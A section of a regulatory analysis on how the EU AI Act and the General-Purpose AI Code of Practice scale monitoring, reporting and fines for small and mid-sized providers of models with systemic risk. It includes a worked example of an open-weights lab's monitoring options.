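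## Smaller providers and proportionality

Small companies get relief from some of the Code's paperwork but hardly any from monitoring. This is partly because the Act and the Code use "proportionate" to mean both proportionate to the risk and proportionate to the provider's size.

### Proportionate to what?

Under Article 56(2)(d) of the Act, in the amended text from Osborne Clarke, a code's measures for assessing and managing systemic risks "shall be proportionate to the risks" and take their severity and probability into account. Recital (c) of the Code applies this to the degree of scrutiny, especially the level of detail in documentation and reporting, regardless of the provider's headcount.

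The provision on provider size, Article 56(5), is much narrower. It requires key performance indicators and reporting commitments to reflect differences in "size and capacity". The final Code has no formal indicators, so in practice this requirement affects only reporting. Recital (h) of the Code is broader. It says that simplified ways of compliance for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and small mid-caps (SMCs, the next size up) "should be possible as proportionate", but its only example is also an exemption from some reporting.

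Scaling monitoring to risk and scaling it to company size usually lead to the same result, since a small company will often have a weaker model with fewer users. They conflict when a small company releases a dangerous model. Suppose a company of 40 people releases a model that finds software flaws better than anything else on the market. Based on risk, it should monitor that model more closely than a large company monitors a mediocre one, even though its size would make it eligible for lighter requirements.

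The texts give more support to scaling monitoring with the model's risk than with the provider's size. Article 56(5) does not mention monitoring, and under recital (i) the aim of every Measure is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. Risk and size do conflict over paperwork, because recital (c) calls for more detail about a dangerous model, while Commitment 7 allows a small company to provide less. A sensible solution would be for the company to describe the cyber risk in full and shorten the parts on risks that the model barely raises.

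Some relief depends only on risk, so companies of any size can use it. Under Article 52(2), a provider can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk even though it meets the criteria. The argument has to rest on the model's "specific characteristics", so being a small company would not count. The Code's exemptions for similarly safe models also depend on risk, but a new company may find them harder to use than an established competitor would, because it has no earlier model of its own to use as the safe reference.

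### Who counts as small

The Act takes its definition of SMEs from a 2003 Commission recommendation and its definition of SMCs from a 2025 one. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on the definition of small mid-cap enterprises* (2025) contains the SMC definition. The Council of the European Union describes the SMC limits as three times those for SMEs.

| | Staff | Annual turnover | Balance sheet total |
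|---|---|---|---|
| SME | Fewer than 250 | Up to €50 million | Up to €43 million |
| SMC | Fewer than 750 | Up to €150 million | Up to €129 million |

To qualify as an SME, a company has to meet the staff limit but only one of the two financial limits. A lab with 100 employees, almost no revenue and €1 billion of investors' money in the bank is therefore an SME. A small lab that belongs to a large technology group normally isn't an SME, because the group's staff and finances also count under the 2003 recommendation.

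The SMC limits may rise elsewhere in EU law. European Family Businesses' *Small Mid-Caps (SMCs)* (2026) reports a provisional agreement of 9 June 2026 on limits of 1,000 employees, €200 million in turnover and €172 million in assets. The agreement is part of Omnibus IV, a separate package of laws. The AI Act refers to the 2025 recommendation, so the higher limits do not apply to it automatically.

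The Code uses the terms SME and SMC without defining them, and until July 2026 the Act did not define them either. Lawmakers then added both definitions to Article 3 of the Act. They also apply to the Code, because its glossary adopts the definitions in that article.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, did more for small companies that make AI systems than for those that make models:

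- SMCs with high-risk systems can now submit simplified technical documentation, as SMEs already could.
- SMEs can meet parts of the rules on quality management in a simpler way, provided they have no partner or linked enterprises. Previously only microenterprises could.
- SMEs and SMCs will have priority access to any regulatory sandbox (a supervised testing environment) that the AI Office sets up for AI systems.
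- SMCs now share the lower fine ceilings that SMEs have under Article 99, except for prohibited practices.

None of this relief applies to the monitoring of models with systemic risk, because the amendments left Article 55 unchanged. In recital 6, the European Union says that measures for small operators should extend to SMCs "where appropriate", while safeguarding the Act's level of protection. The recital does not discuss general-purpose models. Lawmakers may have expected very few small companies to have a model with systemic risk.

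A small provider could still cite recital 109 of the original Act, under which compliance by model providers should take account of their size and allow simplified methods for SMEs. But that recital comes before those on systemic risk, and Article 55 does not mention size. The AI Office might accept a shorter explanation on the basis of the recital, but it is a weak justification for doing less monitoring.

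The amendments did not change the fines for model providers either. Under Article 99, an SME's maximum fine is the *lower* of a percentage of turnover and a fixed amount. Under Article 101, which covers model providers, it is the *higher* of the two for companies of every size. For a company with a turnover of €20 million, the difference is large:

| | Breach involving an AI system (Article 99(4)) | Breach involving a general-purpose model (Article 101) |
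|---|---|---|
| 3% of turnover | €600,000 | €600,000 |
| Fixed amount | €15 million | €15 million |
| **Maximum fine** | **€600,000** | **€15 million** |

The AI Office can apply both ceilings to the same company. Since July 2026 it has also supervised most AI systems that companies build on their own models, and the new Article 75c applies the Article 99 ceilings to those systems. This company could be fined up to €600,000 for a fault in its chatbot, but up to three-quarters of a year's turnover for a fault in the underlying model.

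The Commission must keep any fine proportionate, so it would struggle to justify the full €15 million for limited monitoring that led to no harm. But Article 101 doesn't require it to consider small companies' economic viability, which Article 99 requires for national penalties.

### What the Code gives smaller Signatories

Samwald and colleagues give SMEs and SMCs the following relief:

| Provision | Relief |
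|---|---|
| Monitoring and evaluator access (Measure 3.5) | They may contact the AI Office, which "may provide support or resources" |
| Outside evaluations before release (Appendix 3.5) | The same offer |
| Model Reports (Commitment 7) | Less detail, to the extent that their size and capacity make this necessary |
| Overseeing risk management (Measure 8.1) | One member of the supervisory body can have the main responsibility, instead of a committee |
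| Supporting and monitoring risk management (Measure 8.1) | At least one senior executive has the task, with no express ban on that person also running research or products |
| Assurance (Measure 8.1) | The supervisory body reviews risk management periodically, without a separate internal audit function |
| Reporting in general (recital (h)) | They "may be exempted from some reporting commitments" |

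Under Measure 3.5, a small company may ask the AI Office for help, but the Office does not have to agree. The offer of help does not suspend any of the company's duties in the meantime. Measure 3.5 does not exempt small companies from monitoring, considering the eleven methods or giving independent evaluators access.

The reporting exemption in recital (h) is also of limited use, because no Measure implements it. Under Commitment 7, a small company can shorten its Model Report but still has to write one. Commitment 9, on serious incidents, makes no allowance for size. A Signatory with 40 employees has the same two days as OpenAI to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The company could ask the AI Office for an exemption, but the Code contains no procedure for granting one.

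The relief that Measure 8.1 gives smaller providers could make monitoring slightly worse, because in a small company the executive who decides on launches may also judge whether the monitoring results are alarming. Larger companies have to separate those roles if they want to rely on the Measure's presumption of compliance.

A company's size could still affect what counts as "appropriate", but only to a limited extent. The Code's definition of the word does not mention a company's resources. A small company can choose the cheaper of two methods that work about equally well, but it cannot use a low budget to justify inadequate monitoring.

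### A company of 120 people

Suppose a company with 120 employees and a turnover of €20 million publishes the weights of a model with systemic risk, so that anyone can download and run it. The company signed the Code and has no chatbot or other service of its own. Its main concern is cyber offence, and no earlier model is similar enough for it to use the exemptions. It could use the eleven methods as follows:

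| Method | What the company can afford | What it cannot do or see |
|---|---|---|
| 1. User feedback | A discussion page beside the download | Hears mostly from developers, rarely from the people using their products |
| 2. Reporting channels | A mailbox and a web form that does not ask for a name | Victims may not know which model was involved |
| 3. Incident forms | A form that asks for the details the Code requires in incident reports | Same problem |
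| 4. Bug bounties | A small programme with capped rewards | Users can train the safeguards away, so paying for jailbreaks achieves little |
| 5. Community evaluations | Taking part in existing ones | Little, since anyone can test the model |
| 6. Stakeholder dialogue | Regular calls with a few cybersecurity agencies and large users | Cannot meet every affected group often |
| 7. Watching public sources | Regular searches by one or two analysts | Misses private use |
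| 8. Scientific study | Answering researchers' questions and sharing documentation | Cannot pay for large studies |
| 9. Logging and provenance | Adding a watermark, if a suitable one exists | Has no logs, and users can often remove watermarks |
| 10. Breaches of use restrictions | Following up reports from outside | Cannot watch accounts, and a fully open licence may contain no restrictions to breach |
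| 11. Hidden reasoning | Studying the reasoning of its own copy | Cannot see the reasoning in other people's copies |

The company can therefore afford some version of most of the methods. However, it cannot log use or observe the model's reasoning in other people's copies, and a company a hundred times larger would have the same problem if it released a model in this way.

The company can recover some of the missing information from businesses that host the model for their own customers, because they have logs. The Code encourages agreements to share information along the value chain. The company might ask the largest hosts to report serious misuse and provide anonymous statistics, within the limits of data protection law. It probably can't force them to unless the model's licence requires it.

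An appropriate combination for this model could be:

- a reporting channel and an incident form, with somebody reading the messages every working day
- frequent searches of malware reports, forums and the sites where people share modified versions of the model
- agreements with the largest hosting companies
- contact with outside researchers, and new tests whenever someone publishes a better way to bring out the model's hacking abilities

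Each part can catch problems the others miss. Victims and hosts can report attacks that nobody discusses in public, searches can find modified versions that nobody reports, and new tests can reveal abilities that attackers have not yet used. Two or three full-time staff could perhaps do this work. The company could leave out a leaderboard and a bug bounty, provided it had considered both.

It is uncertain whether the AI Office would accept this combination. The combination would miss a criminal group that ran the model on its own computers and told nobody, but so would all eleven methods together. The company has to account for such undetected use when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, its safety margin must allow for the limits of its risk assessment, and searching more forums will not make up for a margin that is too small.

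A better solution might be to release the model in stages. Measure 5.1's examples of safety mitigations include expanding access gradually based on monitoring and not offering the parameters for download at first. The company could run the model on its own or rented servers for several months, analyse the logs and then decide whether to publish the parameters. This would cost more, but the company would get its best evidence while it could still restrict access.

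If monitoring revealed a serious problem after publication, the company could only remove the download, warn users and hosts, and publish a safer version. Removing the download might end the company's monitoring duty under the Code, which lasts only until the model is retired from the market. It is unclear whether a model counts as retired while other websites still offer it. The Act's duty to keep track of serious incidents does not end when a model is retired.

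A company that publishes its model's weights can meet most of its duty to give independent evaluators access at almost no extra cost, because Measure 3.5 accepts a public download. It still has to publish its criteria for selecting evaluators and, if it has kept back a version with fewer safeguards, give them access to that as well. A small company with a closed model would have to pay for the evaluators' computing power, so the AI Office's offer of support would be worth more to it.

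### Should smaller providers get more relief?

One argument for more relief is that searching for misuse of a model costs roughly the same whether the provider earns €20 million or €20 billion a year, so the burden is far heavier for the smaller one. Large companies, which have logs and specialised teams, also do the most to set best practice. If the AI Office expects the same from every provider, fewer small companies may enter the market, which would leave the most capable models with a handful of large firms.

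The current rules are also inconsistent. The Act gives simpler documentation requirements and a low cap on fines to a small company that makes a high-risk tool for screening job applications, but neither to one that makes a general-purpose model with systemic risk.

The main argument against lighter requirements for smaller providers is that the harm from a cyber attack does not depend on the size of the model's developer. A small provider with weak monitoring may also attract criminals, particularly if larger competitors have become better at detecting them.

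Small companies with such models may not be poor either. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice and costs €2 an hour to rent, a training run at the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about €14 million. Three monitoring staff at €150,000 each would cost €450,000 a year, or around 3% of the training cost. The comparison understates the cost of monitoring a little, because the company pays for training once and for monitoring every year. But a company that can raise €14 million for a training run can usually budget for three monitoring staff.

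A general exemption for SMEs is harder to defend because of how SMEs are defined. It would cover a lab with €1 billion in the bank but few employees and little revenue, even though that lab could easily afford good monitoring. An exemption based on how much money a company had raised or spent on training would be better targeted, though more complicated.

On balance, there is a good case for easing paperwork and fines for smaller providers, but a weak case for easing monitoring. Lawmakers could require the Commission to consider a small provider's economic viability when it sets a fine, as Article 99 already requires of member states. Copying the lower ceiling from Article 99 would be riskier, since €600,000 might not deter a company with rich investors.

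Practical help with monitoring would be better than an exemption because it would lower small providers' costs without reducing how much they monitor. The AI Office could run a shared channel for incident reports, pass on information about malware and help small providers find evaluators. Measure 3.5 already allows it to offer such support, and Samwald and colleagues recognise in recital (e) that providers can save effort by sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure.
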